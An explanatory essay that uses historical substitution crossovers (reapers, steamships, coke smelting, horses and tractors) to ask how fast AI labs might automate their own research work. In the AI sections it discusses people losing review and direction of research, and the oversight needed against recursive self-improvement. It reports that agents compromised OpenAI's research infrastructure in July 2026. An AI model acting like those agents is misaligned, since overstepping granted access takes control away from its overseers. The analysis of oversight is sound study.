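# What historical substitution crossovers suggest about automating AI research labor

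## Substitution crossovers and the work of AI research

A substitution crossover is the point at which a new technology becomes cheaper than the older way of doing a job. The *incumbent input* is the animal, worker, fuel or machine that did the job before the new technology arrived. Horses were the incumbent input on farms before tractors, as telephone operators were in exchanges before automatic switches. Some incumbents vanished within years of the crossover, while others lasted for generations. AI companies now have to think about a crossover in their own work, as they hand more of the job of building the next AI model to their existing models. It is unclear how long the researchers and engineers who used to do all of that work will keep doing some of it.

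Andy Jones, one of the first researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote *Horses* (2025) as a five-minute workshop talk that summer and posted it in December. It compares AI with engines and computer chess. Engines improved by about 20% a decade for two hundred years, or roughly 38-fold in total. This had no effect on horses for the first 120 years, but then nine in ten American horses disappeared between 1930 and 1950. Computer chess also improved at an even pace, yet grandmasters went from nearly always beating computers to nearly always losing in about a decade. Jones says steady progress led to sudden equivalence in both cases. Spending on AI data centers has also grown steadily, and Jones expects people to get much less than the two decades that horses had.

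The short note *step changes from steady progress* explains that steady progress can look sudden because performance against a fixed standard follows an S-curve. Suppose a machine's skill rises by the same amount every year, and its chance of beating a person at some task is 1/(1 + e^−t), where t is the number of years since the two were equal. Five years before equality, the machine wins less than 1% of the time. Two years before, it wins 12%, and two years after, 88%. Someone who tracks only the wins sees almost no change for a long time, then sees the person go from usually winning to usually losing within four years.

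Jones's evidence about AI research comes from one part of one job, answering questions from new hires. In 2024 Jones and other long-serving staff answered about 4,000 of these questions a month. In December of that year Claude became good enough to answer some of them. Six months later Jones was getting 80% fewer questions, and Claude was answering 30,000 a month. According to Conffab's *Horses* (2025), a post about the essay, Jones's chart shows the AI's answers climbing from October 2024 and overtaking the human ones by early 2025. Something similar seems to have happened at OpenAI, whose *Research acceleration* (2026) reports falling traffic in one of the main internal channels where its researchers ask other teams for technical help.

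If the 80% drop holds for the whole group, people went from answering 4,000 questions a month to about 800, so at most 3,200 questions moved from people to Claude. That is about a ninth of the questions Claude was answering. Most of Claude's work was therefore new, made up of questions that people hadn't been asking colleagues before or that came with a larger intake of new hires.

### Parity, crossover and replacement

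Jones's word "equivalence" covers several events that need not happen together. *Capability parity* comes when the new technology can do the job as well as the incumbent, regardless of cost. The *crossover* comes when it does the job at a lower full cost than the incumbent. Replacement comes when someone actually switches.

Capability parity, crossover and actual replacement can be years apart, as an invented example shows. A bottling plant pays ten inspectors $40,000 a year each to look for cracked bottles. In year 0 a manufacturer brings out a camera system that finds cracks as reliably as the inspectors do, which is capability parity. The system costs $900,000 a year in total, counting the lease, electricity, repairs and the good bottles it throws away, so the owner keeps the inspectors. Its cost falls by 15% a year and drops just below the inspectors' $400,000 in year 5, which is the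 crossover. But the owner has bought bad machines before and wants to watch another plant use the cameras first. The cameras replace the inspectors in year 9, when the inspectors cost nearly twice as much as the cameras.

All of this happened within about six months for the new hires' questions at Anthropic. By Jones's estimate, Claude costs a thousand times less than Jones does, and less per word than the cheapest human labor anywhere, which suggests that cost was no obstacle.

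A crossover depends on the full cost of an AI answer, which is the price of producing it, plus the cost of checking it, plus the chance that it is wrong times the cost of the mistake. Suppose a new hire can ask a colleague, whose answer takes $20 of working time and is always right, or Claude, whose answer costs two cents. If the new hire spends $5 of time checking Claude's answer, and one answer in twenty is wrong and takes $60 to fix, the full cost is $8.02, so Claude is still cheaper by a factor of about two and a half. If one answer in four is wrong, Claude is no longer cheaper, and lowering its price further would hardly help. These numbers are made up, but they show why a thousandfold price gap alone doesn't settle whether a crossover has happened, especially in work where mistakes are expensive and hard to spot.

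### Measuring the speed of a switch

The *adoption lag* is the time between a user's crossover and that user's switch. For the bottling plant, it is four years. The *takeover time* is how long the new technology takes to go from 10% of the work in a whole field to 90%. If cameras do 10% of all bottle inspection in year 6 and 90% in year 20, the takeover time is fourteen years. It can be long even when every owner switches promptly, because plants with low wages or odd bottles reach their crossover later than the others.

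Jones compares the decades it took machines to overcome horses with the years it took for chess masters and the six months it took for Jones. The horse figure covers every kind of work that horses did across a whole country. The chess figure measures who wins, which is a matter of capability and not replacement. The six months cover one task in one company, where switching meant typing a question into a different window. A single farm that bought a tractor might also have switched in a season. Jones's sequence is therefore weak evidence that substitution in general is speeding up, but decent evidence that AI can take over some tasks inside an AI company very fast.

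How much the incumbent input still matters after a switch depends on how it works with the new one. A *complement* is an input that becomes more valuable when another becomes cheaper or more plentiful. In an example from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, human reviewers' time became the bottleneck as Claude wrote more of the company's code.

The *elasticity of substitution* measures how easily one input replaces another. Here, it is the percentage by which the ratio of machine work to human work rises when machine work becomes 1% cheaper relative to human work. With an elasticity of 2, a 10% fall in the relative price of machine work raises the ratio by about 20%, and a larger share of the budget goes to machines. With an elasticity of 0.5, the same price fall raises the ratio by only about 5%, and a larger share of the budget goes to humans.

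The dividing line is an elasticity of substitution of 1. Economists often use formulas in which this elasticity is constant. Here M is machine work and H is human work. They have equal weight, and both start at one unit, which gives an output of 1.

- With an elasticity of 0.5, output is 2MH/(M + H). Ten units of machine work raise it to 1.8 and a thousand units to just under 2. It never reaches 2 unless people do more.
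- With an elasticity of 2, output is (√M + √H)²/4. A thousand units of machine work raise it to 266, and if the people then stop working altogether it is still 250.

If the elasticity of substitution is below 1, the scarcer input limits output, so a company would still need its people no matter how many AI systems it ran, whereas above 1 it could manage without them. Jones's essay isn't enough to determine the value for AI research, because it covers a task where Claude needed very little help.

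A falling human share of the work also does not necessarily mean fewer workers. In Jones's example, the human share fell from 100% to under 3%, while the number of answers people gave fell to a fifth of its earlier level. Had total demand grown more, human work might not have fallen. If AI takes three-quarters of the work and the total quadruples, people have as much to do as before. Even when human work on one task falls, the worker may have other tasks. Answering questions was only part of Jones's job, and one OpenAI team whose office hours had emptied stopped holding them and spent the time improving its systems. The share reported in Campbell (2026), *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, therefore does not show how many people Anthropic employs.

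### What AI researchers and engineers do

Question-answering is a small part of AI research, so a forecast about the whole field needs a list of the tasks involved. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, provides one. O\*NET is a database of about 1,000 American occupations that economists use to study automation task by task. Its entry for computer research scientists is too vague to be of much use here (one task is "analyze problems to develop solutions"), so Epoch AI compiled its own list of more than sixty tasks from a literature review and brainstorming, and sorted them into six phases.

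| Phase | The work | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | Choosing what to work on, what to continue and where resources go | Whether to scale up a new training recipe |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications | Planning an experiment that would test an idea |
| Build | Code and datasets | Writing the code for that experiment |
| Run | Training and evaluation runs, hardware, serving models to users | Noticing that a training run has gone wrong and restoring it |
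| Analyze | Interpreting experiments, models, deployments and outside research | Working out why a model scored badly on a test |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status and decisions | A memo on the main results |

Together the phases make up the *AI development loop*, the repeated cycle that produces the next AI model. OpenAI says a failure at any step of its own research can hold up the entire loop. It expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more and more of its researchers' time.

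Epoch AI also scored each task from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. At 2 the AI assists, but a person does most of the work. At 3 the AI does large pieces under close direction. At 4 it "leads", completing most of the task from a broad request while a person supervises, corrects and approves. *AI-led work* means work at this level. At 5 the AI works with little or no human involvement. The scores are Epoch AI's own judgments, which it calls quite subjective.

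The list has another weakness, which Epoch AI admits. It describes how people do research now, and AI systems might do it differently. For instance, they may not need to write each other memos. A task can disappear without any machine learning to do it, much as tractors ended the work of feeding plow horses. Counting automated tasks could therefore understate how far the automation of research has gone.

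### What leaving the loop could mean

People might leave the loop in the sense that they stop doing hands-on work, such as writing code and running experiments, and hand it to *agents*, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks using tools and limited human guidance. Some people already work this way. *When AI builds itself* quotes an Anthropic employee who had not written any code for about five months. This changes the job a great deal, but people need not lose much control, since they still set the aims and review the results.

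Giving up human review, so that an AI system's work takes effect before any person has read it, is a bigger step. The pressure to do this comes from the bottleneck described above, because if people can't read code as fast as Claude writes it, their reading limits how fast the work can go. Anthropic already has Claude check every proposed change to its code for defects. When Anthropic looked back at past incidents on claude.ai, it found that this check would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind them. The check is useful alongside human review, since people had missed those bugs, but on its own it would have let about two-thirds of them through.

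People could also lose their say over which problems to pursue, which results to believe, and whether to train a larger model, release it or stop. As of September 2026 OpenAI said that its people still made these choices, and high-level planning was a minimal fraction of what its coding agents wrote. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, describes the danger as a shift from AI that "collaborates" to AI that "leads" by choosing the direction of research. Epoch AI uses "leads" in a weaker sense, in which a person still makes the request and approves the result, and readers of the companies' figures can easily confuse the two.

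People could also lose real influence over the direction of research before they lose formal authority over it. Suppose a research director chooses between two projects based on memos that an AI system wrote about experiments it designed and analyzed. The director still makes the decision, but it's less clear how much they contribute to it. A company could go through all of these changes without dismissing anyone, which is one reason headcounts are a poor measure of human control.

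### Why the speed matters

The evidence therefore has to show how long people keep doing, reviewing or directing a phase of the work once AI can do it as well as they can and at lower full cost. Forecasts of AI capability do not cover this delay. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but that target is for what a system can do under human supervision. Governments would have many years to respond if replacement after that date went as it did on American farms, but only until about September 2028 if it went as it did for Jones's questions.

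The worry behind the question is *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems develop better AI systems, which then do the same. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the field must not let this process run without human oversight, because alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, is still so uncertain. Kaplan was answering a proposal from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, for companies to adopt common limits on their models and cross each one only after their ability to understand and monitor AI behavior had reached a set milestone. Such a scheme needs people who still know the work well enough to judge whether a milestone has been met.

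It also needs time, and there may be less of that than before. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports on a study of Anthropic's internal data by the evaluation group METR. METR estimated that the company was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that much of the gain was due to AI itself. Outsiders could not have seen this, which is why Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how much of their research AI performs.

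Faster automation might also help safety. OpenAI points out that an automated AI researcher could work on alignment, but says it cannot assume safety will keep pace with capability. An incident at OpenAI helps show why human oversight matters. In July 2026 the company discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down a service used for training and paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks while staff tightened the controls. Agreements between companies or countries take far longer to arrange than a pause like this. Anthropic cites the treaty that removed intermediate-range nuclear missiles as proof that rivals can verify each other's restraint, but notes that such arrangements took decades to build.

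## How a price threshold turns into adoption

A new machine usually costs its owner a fixed sum each year, however little work it does. A small user may therefore lose money on a machine that saves a large user a lot, and the two can reach the crossover years apart even though both pay the same price. This is much of the reason past substitutions were slow.

Suppose a machine costs F a year to own and a for each unit of work it does, while the incumbent input costs b a unit. A user with q units of work a year saves money by switching when

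F + aq < bq.

The break-even volume, at which the two methods cost the same, is

q* = F / (b − a).

If a machine costs $1,000 a year to own and $1 per job to run, and the same job costs $3 by hand, the machine pays for itself above 500 jobs a year. Lower machine prices, lower running costs and higher wages all reduce this threshold. But if running the machine costs as much per job as the old method, it saves nothing at any volume, even if the machine itself is free.

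### The mechanical reaper

The classic case is the reaper, a horse-drawn machine for cutting grain. Farm workers previously used a cradle, a scythe with wooden fingers that catch the stalks. Obed Hussey patented a reaper in 1833 and Cyrus McCormick patented another in 1834, yet American farmers bought few until the mid-1850s. *Reaping the Benefits of the Reaper* (Rhodes, 2016) reports that McCormick sold two in 1840 and 29 in 1843. In 1859, McCormick and two brothers made and sold more than 5,000.

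The traditional explanation for the surge was the Crimean War, which limited Russian grain exports and drove up the price of wheat. In *The Mechanization of Reaping in the Ante-Bellum Midwest* (1966), the economist Paul David argued instead that most farms had been too small for a reaper to pay, and that the threshold size fell sharply in the 1850s.

Pomfret (1974), in *The Introduction of the Mechanical Reaper in Canada 1850-70*, sets out David's formula before applying it to Ontario. The yearly cost of a reaper is

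c = (d + r/2)C,

where C is the purchase price, d is the share of that price lost to wear each year, and r is the interest rate. The interest is halved because, over the machine's life, the owner has on average half the price tied up in it. If the reaper saves L days of labor on each acre and a day's labor costs w, the farmer breaks even at c/(Lw) acres of grain.

David assumed a ten-year life and 6% interest, so a reaper cost 13% of its price each year. It saved about 0.273 of a day's labor per acre. In 1849–53 a reaper's price was about 98 days' wages for a farm worker, so its yearly cost was 12.7 days' wages and the threshold was about 46 acres. Then railroad building drew workers away from farms and pushed up farm wages. By 1854–57 a reaper's price was about 74 days' wages, and the threshold was about 35 acres.

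*Pre-Frontier Reaper Adoption in the Shenandoah* compares these thresholds with the average acreage of grain per farm. The threshold was 21 acres above the average in the first period and only 5 acres above it in the second. The gap narrowed by 16 acres, about 11 because of the change in prices and the rest because farms were larger.

### Farmers who shared a machine

David assumed that each farmer bought a reaper alone and used it on one farm. Olmstead (1975), in *The Mechanization of Reaping and Mowing in American Agriculture, 1833–1870*, checked this against random samples from McCormick's sales ledgers and found that 24% of the reapers sold in 1854 and 23% in 1859 went to two or more joint buyers. Other farmers hired a machine. McCormick advertised as early as 1849 that many owners had earned back the price in one year by harvesting for their neighbors. That was a sales pitch, but farmers'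 diaries also record sharing.

Olmstead concluded that the break-even calculation should count all the acres a machine cuts, whoever owns them. Two neighbors with 20 acres each could pass David's 35-acre threshold by sharing a reaper. A farmer who hired a reaper had no fixed cost to recover and needed only to compare the charge per acre with the cost of cutting by hand. The usual charge was 50 to 75 cents an acre. A worker with a cradle cut about two acres a day, so at a harvest wage of $1.50 a day, cutting an acre by hand cost 75 cents. Hiring a reaper could save a little if the charge included the crew, and probably nothing if the farmer had to supply one.

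The formula still holds despite this objection, but farm size matters less the more easily farmers can share a reaper. Pomfret points out that farm size would not matter at all if sharing cost nothing, and that David's version would hold exactly if sharing were prohibitively expensive. Pomfret found no evidence that Ontario farmers shared reapers, and suggests why they might not have. The machines weighed over half a ton, the harvest lasted about two weeks at most, and whoever used the reaper second would lose more grain because overripe heads shatter.

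Olmstead also thought David had assumed too long a life for the reaper and too low an interest rate. In the 1850s, a committee of the Illinois State Agricultural Society assumed that a reaper lasted five years, and one manufacturer's credit terms in 1860 worked out to 29% interest. Even at 10% interest, a five-year life raises the yearly cost from 13% of the purchase price to 25%, which raises the threshold by 92%. *The Mechanization of Reaping and Mowing in American Agriculture, 1833–1870* (Lewis Jones, 1977), a critical comment with the same title as Olmstead's paper, corrected an earlier claim that the threshold more than doubled. *The Diffusion of the Reaper* (Olmstead, 1979) then put the effect of revising two of David's numbers at about 93%.

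This large correction would put the two thresholds at about 90 and 68 acres, when the average farm in the later period had about 30 acres of grain. If so, few farmers could have justified buying a reaper for their own fields alone, which makes sharing more important in explaining adoption. The correction also shows how easily a confidently stated crossover date can depend on a guess about how long the machine will last.

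### Why one falling price produces a gradual curve

A comparison with the average farm has another weakness, which Olmstead noticed. It leaves open the possibility that no farm at all was above the threshold. What matters is how many farms lie on each side of it, and Pomfret therefore used the whole distribution of farm sizes. If f(x) is the share of farms with x acres of grain and S is the threshold, the share of farms that should own a reaper is

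R = ∫ f(x) dx, taken from S upward.

R is the area under the curve to the right of the threshold. In a hypothetical county, farms average 35 acres of grain, spread in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 acres. Falling reaper prices lower the threshold by 5 acres every year, and every farmer buys a reaper as soon as it pays.

| Year | Threshold (acres) | Farms with a reaper, per 100 |
|---|---:|---:|
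| 0 | 60 | 1 |
| 1 | 55 | 2 |
| 2 | 50 | 7 |
| 3 | 45 | 16 |
| 4 | 40 | 31 |
| 5 | 35 | 50 |
| 6 | 30 | 69 |
| 7 | 25 | 84 |
| 8 | 20 | 93 |
| 9 | 15 | 98 |

The threshold falls in a straight line, but adoption follows an S-curve much like the logistic curve that forecasters often fit to such data. Reaper use takes about five years to rise from 10% of farms to 90%, even though every farmer in this county switches from the cradle as soon as his farm meets the threshold.

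If farm sizes follow a bell curve, the takeover time is 2.56 times their standard deviation divided by the yearly fall in the threshold. A fast-improving technology can therefore still spread slowly if its users differ enough.

The same change in price also has very different effects at different times. The first 5-acre fall in the table adds fewer than two farms in a hundred, while the fall from 40 acres to 35 adds nineteen. Pomfret found such a critical region in Ontario, where changes in wages or farm size that had made little difference began to matter a great deal. Pomfret estimates that the threshold there fell from just under 250 acres of total farmland in 1860 to 122 acres in 1870. The value of Canadian farm implement output grew more than sixfold between the 1861 and 1871 censuses.

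Better machines lowered the Ontario threshold more than changes in prices did. The early reaper needed one person to drive and another to rake the cut grain off the platform, while a later model raked automatically. If a reaper cut ten acres a day, which took five people with cradles, the early model saved three workers and the later one saved four. That difference alone lowers the threshold by a quarter. Pomfret ranked such improvements first among the causes of adoption, larger farms second, and wages and reaper prices last. David had ranked prices above farm size, and Pomfret thought this was because David looked only at the average farm.

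Causation could also run the other way, since a farmer with a reaper can harvest more and so may plant more. Pomfret took this seriously but judged the effect small in Ontario. The reaper saved perhaps 2.5 cents a bushel, while the Toronto price of wheat rose by more than a dollar.

Users can disagree about the threshold even when they own similar machines. *The Combine Harvester in Missouri* reports that most owners of ten-foot combines, which cut and thresh grain in one pass, thought a farmer needed at least 100 acres to justify one, though some thought 70 or 75 was enough. Such disagreement spreads adoption over an even longer time.

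### Steamships and the length of the voyage

Steamships replaced sailing ships on short routes first. A steamer had to carry coal, which took up room that paying cargo could have filled, and a longer voyage needed more of it.

A hypothetical steamer has room for 2,000 tons of coal and cargo combined, covers 200 miles a day and burns 40 tons of coal a day. A 3,000-mile voyage takes 600 tons of coal, which leaves 1,400 tons for cargo. A 6,000-mile voyage without refueling takes 1,200 tons of coal, which leaves only 800 tons for cargo. If engineers halve the ship's coal use, it can carry 1,400 tons of cargo over 6,000 miles. If 1,400 tons was just enough to compete with sail, the better engine at least doubles the distance over which steam can compete.

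Compound engines, which expand the steam in two stages, achieved a saving on this scale. According to Sea History (1992), they needed 2 pounds of coal or less for each horsepower-hour, while simple engines typically burned over 4. *Break-Even Distance between Sail and Steam, 1850-1890* also links longer steam routes to better boilers and pistons.

C. Knick Harley's *The Shift from Sailing Ships to Steamships, 1850–1890* (1971) traces the consequences. In 1865 the longest route on which steam could compete was the Mediterranean fruit trade, at roughly 3,000 miles. Steamers took about 25 years to spread through the bulk trades on longer routes. The cost differences that decided this were quite small. Harley estimated that in the early 1870s a steamer's cost per million ton-miles of cargo was £100 on a 1,000-mile voyage and £114 on a 10,000-mile one.

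A route could also change suddenly. *Shipping, Technological Change* explains that the Suez Canal cut the voyage from Britain to India by about half when it opened in 1869, and that sailing ships could not use it. Steamships could compete on the India route at once, but Britain's trade with Australia and New Zealand still went largely by sail around 1900. A count of all ships would show a slow transition, although the owners on any one route might have had little reason to hesitate once steam was cheaper there.

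Freight costs don't capture steam's speed advantage. *From Sail to Steam* (2025), a study of ships arriving in Barcelona, found that steam cut travel times by roughly 61–70%, with larger effects in winter. Slow voyages add to the full cost of sail for merchants with perishable or valuable goods, so they might choose steam even at a higher freight rate.

Steamships also created work for sailing ships. *The Collier Problem* describes how sailing ships carried coal to the stations where steamers refueled, because sail was cheaper over long distances. It cites an estimate that the P&O line needed 170 sailing colliers to supply 50 steamships. Sail thus complemented steam on some routes while steam was replacing it on others.

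### Coke, charcoal and a misleading starting date

In 1709 Abraham Darby smelted iron with coke, a fuel made from coal, at Coalbrookdale in England. Most British ironmasters kept using charcoal for at least another forty years. This looks like a very long adoption lag, which historians have blamed on secrecy or conservatism.

Charles Hyde reconstructed costs from ironworks' accounts in *The Adoption of Coke-Smelting by the British Iron Industry, 1709–1790* (1973). He found that charcoal was cheaper for most of this period. Coke iron was also harder to refine into the wrought iron that most customers wanted. Darby could use it profitably because it suited the thin-walled pots that the Coalbrookdale works cast. Around the middle of the century, the cost of coke smelting fell while charcoal became more expensive, and ironmasters who built new furnaces then chose coke. By 1788 coke furnaces made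 about four-fifths of Britain's pig iron.

The switch to coke therefore took almost eighty years from the invention, but less than forty from the crossover. Anyone who cites coke as evidence that industries are slow to accept a better method is counting from too early a date. The reaper may be a similar case, because for some of the twenty years between Hussey's patent and the sales boom, the machine was still crude and not worth its price on most farms.

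### What old equipment does to the comparison

Even after the 1750s, some ironmasters had good reason to keep their charcoal furnaces, because they had already paid for them and could not get that money back by switching. Under the *sunk-cost rule*, an owner of old equipment should compare only its running cost with the full cost of the new equipment, while someone who owns neither should compare the full cost of both.

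Suppose a print shop owns a press that costs $5,000 a year to run. Anyone buying the same press today would also pay $1,500 a year for the machine, for a total of $6,500. A new kind of press also costs $6,500 a year in total, but that total falls by 5% annually. From next year, anyone opening a print shop should choose the new kind. The owner of the old press should keep it until the new kind's total cost drops below $5,000, which happens in year 6. If the old press breaks beyond repair in year 3, the owner has to buy a press, just as a newcomer does, and should switch then.

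Differences in the age of users' equipment therefore also make adoption gradual. Two print shops of the same size may switch years apart because one bought its press later. The rule applies only to money that the owner can't recover. If the owner could sell the old press for $8,000, keeping it means giving up that $8,000, so the owner switches sooner.

By this reckoning the owner in the example isn't late, because the crossover for that owner comes in year 6. The economist W. E. G. Salter argued that old equipment generally slows the adoption of new techniques, but Pomfret notes that it could hardly have slowed the reaper, since cutting by hand used almost no equipment. The tractor, however, had to replace draft animals. Olmstead's *The Diffusion of the Tractor in American Agriculture* treats its spread as a problem of replacing existing capital, and finds that the shift came far sooner than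 historians had generally thought.

### Thresholds in an AI laboratory

Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, apply similar reasoning to companies that can assign a task to a person or an AI system. They spread the AI's training cost over the number of times the company uses it, then add the cost of running it and a charge for risks such as unreliable work. In the simplest version of their model, the cheaper option gets the whole task. In the model, companies use both people and AI because tasks differ or because a rule reserves some work for people. This theoretical model doesn't estimate what real companies do, but it suggests looking for crossovers one task at a time.

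A laboratory that develops AI has an unusual advantage because it has already trained the model, usually to sell to customers, and the sunk-cost rule removes that expense from the decision to use it internally. The remaining costs are computing time and fitting the model to a particular task, which involves writing instructions, connecting it to the right records and finding a way to check its answers. The fitting cost is the F in the formula, and it may be small compared with the F for a reaper or a steamship. A researcher can also use the model for ten minutes without buying a machine, much as a farmer could hire a reaper by the acre.

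In the earlier example of a new hire's question, asking Claude instead of a colleague saved $11.98. If the laboratory spends $12,000 on setting Claude up to answer such questions, it breaks even after about 1,000 of them. Andy Jones and other Anthropic staff used to answer 4,000 a month, and at that rate breaking even takes about a week. A decision about whether to train a larger model comes up far less often, so the laboratory has few decisions over which to spread the cost of preparing an AI to make them, and a mistake could be enormously expensive.

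Research tasks are therefore like the farms in Ontario. The sixty or so tasks on Epoch AI's list differ in volume, cost of checking and cost of mistakes. Frequent tasks with easily checked answers should cross the threshold first, and any one of them may switch to AI within months, as the new hires' questions did. The share of all research done by AI would rise more gradually, at a speed that depends on how fast the thresholds fall and how widely the tasks differ, which nobody has measured.

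Old equipment should do little to delay the adoption of AI for research. A laboratory has nothing like the charcoal furnace, which was paid for long ago and cheap to keep in use. It cannot recover what it spent recruiting and training its researchers, but their salaries are a running cost, and they can move to other tasks as soon as AI takes over one of theirs. If people still do a research task years after AI can do it at a lower full cost, something other than old equipment must explain the delay.

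## Horses and tractors

Old equipment mattered on American farms, where it consisted of horses and mules. These animals did almost all the heavy pulling in 1910 and very little by 1960. The government counted both animals and tractors throughout this period, which makes this the best documented case of a nearly complete replacement.

The table's counts up to 1950 come from a yearly US Department of Agriculture (USDA) series. The last animal count is the census figure for late 1959 in USDA's *Horses and Mules*. The last tractor count and the shares of pulling power come from Olmstead and Rhode's *Reshaping the Landscape* (2001).

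| Year | Horses and mules on farms (millions) | Tractors (millions) | Tractors' share of farm pulling power |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1910 | 24.2 | 0.001 | near 0% |
| 1920 | 25.7 | 0.25 | 11% |
| 1930 | 19.1 | 0.92 | 40% |
| 1940 | 14.5 | 1.5 | 65% |
| 1950 | 7.8 | 3.6 | 88% |
| 1960 | 3.0 | over 4.5 | 97% |

The number of animals fell by 59% between 1930 and 1950, whereas Andy Jones gave a fall of nine in ten. A fall of almost 90% took about four decades, from the peak of 26.7 million in 1918 to the end of the 1950s. The decline was gradual. Farms lost between 4.6 and 6.7 million animals in each decade after 1920, and the percentage loss rose mainly because fewer animals were left.

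The takeover time, measured by pulling power, was a little over thirty years. But tractors' share of the power overstates how far the animals had declined. Tractors supplied 65% of the power in 1940, when farms still had about two-thirds of the animal power they had in 1920. Most of the tractors' power added to the total instead of replacing animal power. Total pulling power on farms rose more than fourfold between 1910 and 1960, while the harvested area hardly changed.

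Horses disappeared faster from cities than from farms. Olmstead and Rhode cite estimates that the number of horses off farms fell 89%, from 3.45 million in 1910 to 380,000 in 1925. The path between those years is uncertain, since they give a figure of 2.13 million for 1920 and an older USDA table lists about 1.7 million. City horses mostly hauled people and goods, which cars and trucks could also do, while farm horses did more kinds of work.

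### Horses in the railway age

The census counted 4.3 million horses and mules on farms in 1840, 7.4 million in 1860 and 24.0 million in 1910. Railways spread across the country in the same period, so an observer in 1900 would have had good reason to think that horses could survive new machines.

Railways destroyed some horse work. Twenty-nine coaches a day ran between Liverpool and Manchester in early 1830, before the railway there opened, and only one was left by 1833. But trains carried goods and passengers only as far as the station, and horses took them the rest of the way. Cheaper long-distance transport led to more traffic, and so to more of these short trips. In England, the number of horses working in transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

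In the United States, railways also gave prairie farmers a way to sell their grain, and those farmers needed horses and mules to plow. The seven states from North Dakota and Minnesota down to Kansas and Missouri had 0.2 million of these animals in 1840 and 7.5 million in 1910, over a third of the national increase. Settlers would have brought some of them west without railways, so we can't tell from the census how many the railways added. Still, the figures show that a machine can take over one of an incumbent's tasks while demand for the incumbent's other tasks grows by more than the work lost.

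### What early tractors could not do

Steam tractors existed by the 1870s, but according to White's *Economic History of Tractors in the United States* (2008), they weighed over 30,000 pounds and tended to sink into all but the driest soils. The first gasoline tractors, sold from 1902, were nearly as heavy. Ford's Fordson of 1917 was the first successful small tractor, and in 1922 Ford cut its price from $625 to $395. It plowed well but sat too low to weed between rows of growing corn or cotton.

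Manufacturers then widened the range of tasks step by step.

| Date | Improvement | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| After 1922 | Power take-off, a shaft turned by the engine | Power for the machine being towed |
| 1925 | Farmall, a high-clearance tractor from International Harvester | Weeding between rows |
| 1927 | Power lift | Raising the plow at each turn without hand labor |
| 1932 | Rubber tires | Hauling, and work on widely separated fields |
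| 1934 | A smaller and cheaper general-purpose tractor | Work on farms with only one horse or mule |

Farmers who were buying a tractor anyway quickly adopted these improvements. Olmstead and Rhode report that general-purpose models like the Farmall made up 38% of tractor sales in 1935 and 85% in 1940. Within six years of the first rubber tires, 95% of new tractors had them.

*Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology* (Gross, 2016) provides the best evidence that the narrow range of tasks early tractors could do held back adoption. It compares about a thousand Midwestern counties. Wheat needs no weeding between rows, so a Fordson could do most of the work on a wheat farm. Between 1925 and 1930, tractor ownership rose 0.4 percentage points more for each additional percentage point of a county's farmland planted with wheat. Corn acreage made no difference. In the 1930s, after the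 Farmall and its imitators arrived, the pattern reversed and the corn counties caught up. The result held when Gross controlled for farm size, labor costs, farm debt and New Deal spending. In 1940, wheat counties also had more tractors from before 1930, while corn counties had more from after 1935.

The general-purpose tractor might easily have come later. International Harvester's executives voted in 1921 to stop funding the Farmall project, and only the company's president saved it. Gross estimates that if early tractors had spread as fast in corn country as in wheat country, the Midwest would have had about 26% more tractors in 1930.

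### Why farms kept a team

A horse eats whether or not it works, so a farmer saves little by giving it less to do. Most of the saving comes from getting rid of the horse, which the farmer can't do while any necessary task still requires one.

Suppose a farm needs five horses for plowing but only three of them for weeding, and each costs $100 a year to keep. A tractor that can only plow lets the farmer sell two horses and save $200 a year. A tractor that also weeds replaces all five and saves $500. If each tractor costs $350 a year, only the second is worth buying. White notes that plowing often forced farmers to keep one or two more horses than they needed the rest of the year, and a machine that could only plow had to pay for itself by replacing those extra horses. *What steam power and generative AI have in common* gives this as one reason steam never replaced farm horses.

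Many farmers kept some draft animals after buying a tractor. In 1940, 23% of farms had a tractor, and four in five of those also had horses or mules. By 1954, only about a third of farms with tractors still had them. Olmstead and Rhode attribute some of this overlap to inertia but most of it to tasks that tractors could not yet do. They say that by the early 1940s most farms no longer needed horses.

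The remaining horses did less and less work. *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959) reports a survey in which about a third of farms used a horse or mule for at least one day's work in 1956. Two-thirds of those farms used them for fewer than ten days. Horses and mules still pulled the planter on 12% of the corn and cotton acreage and the plow on 9% of the plowed acreage, mostly on small farms without tractors.

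### Farm size and land for feed

Larger farms adopted tractors sooner, as they had with reapers, but tractors also made farms larger. In an Illinois survey from 1916, about a third of the owners who found their tractors profitable had taken on more land, 120 acres on average. Olmstead and Rhode therefore estimated both effects together, using state figures from 1920 to 1959. A 10% increase in cropland per farm raised the odds that a farm had a tractor by about 8%. Farms grew only moderately, so their growth accounts for about 8% of the spread of tractors (measured by the logarithm of the odds). Lower tractor and fuel costs relative to wages account for another 22%. Most of the rest is associated with the passage of time, which would include better tractors and wider knowledge of them, but these effects cannot be separated in the estimate.

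Small farms could also hire a tractor. In studies from 1915 to 1922, at least 40% of tractors did some work for other farms, and owners with little land were especially likely to offer this service. About a quarter of farms in 1940 had neither a tractor nor draft animals, and many of these probably relied on contractors.

Tractors also freed land that had been used to grow feed. A mature farm horse ate the crop from about three acres each year, and from 1880 to 1920 farm draft animals ate the crops from roughly 22% of harvested cropland. Feed for horses and mules on and off farms took up 93 million acres of cropland in 1915 and 5 million in 1960. Farmers used the freed land to grow food and fiber for people, which helped lower crop prices, including the price of feed.

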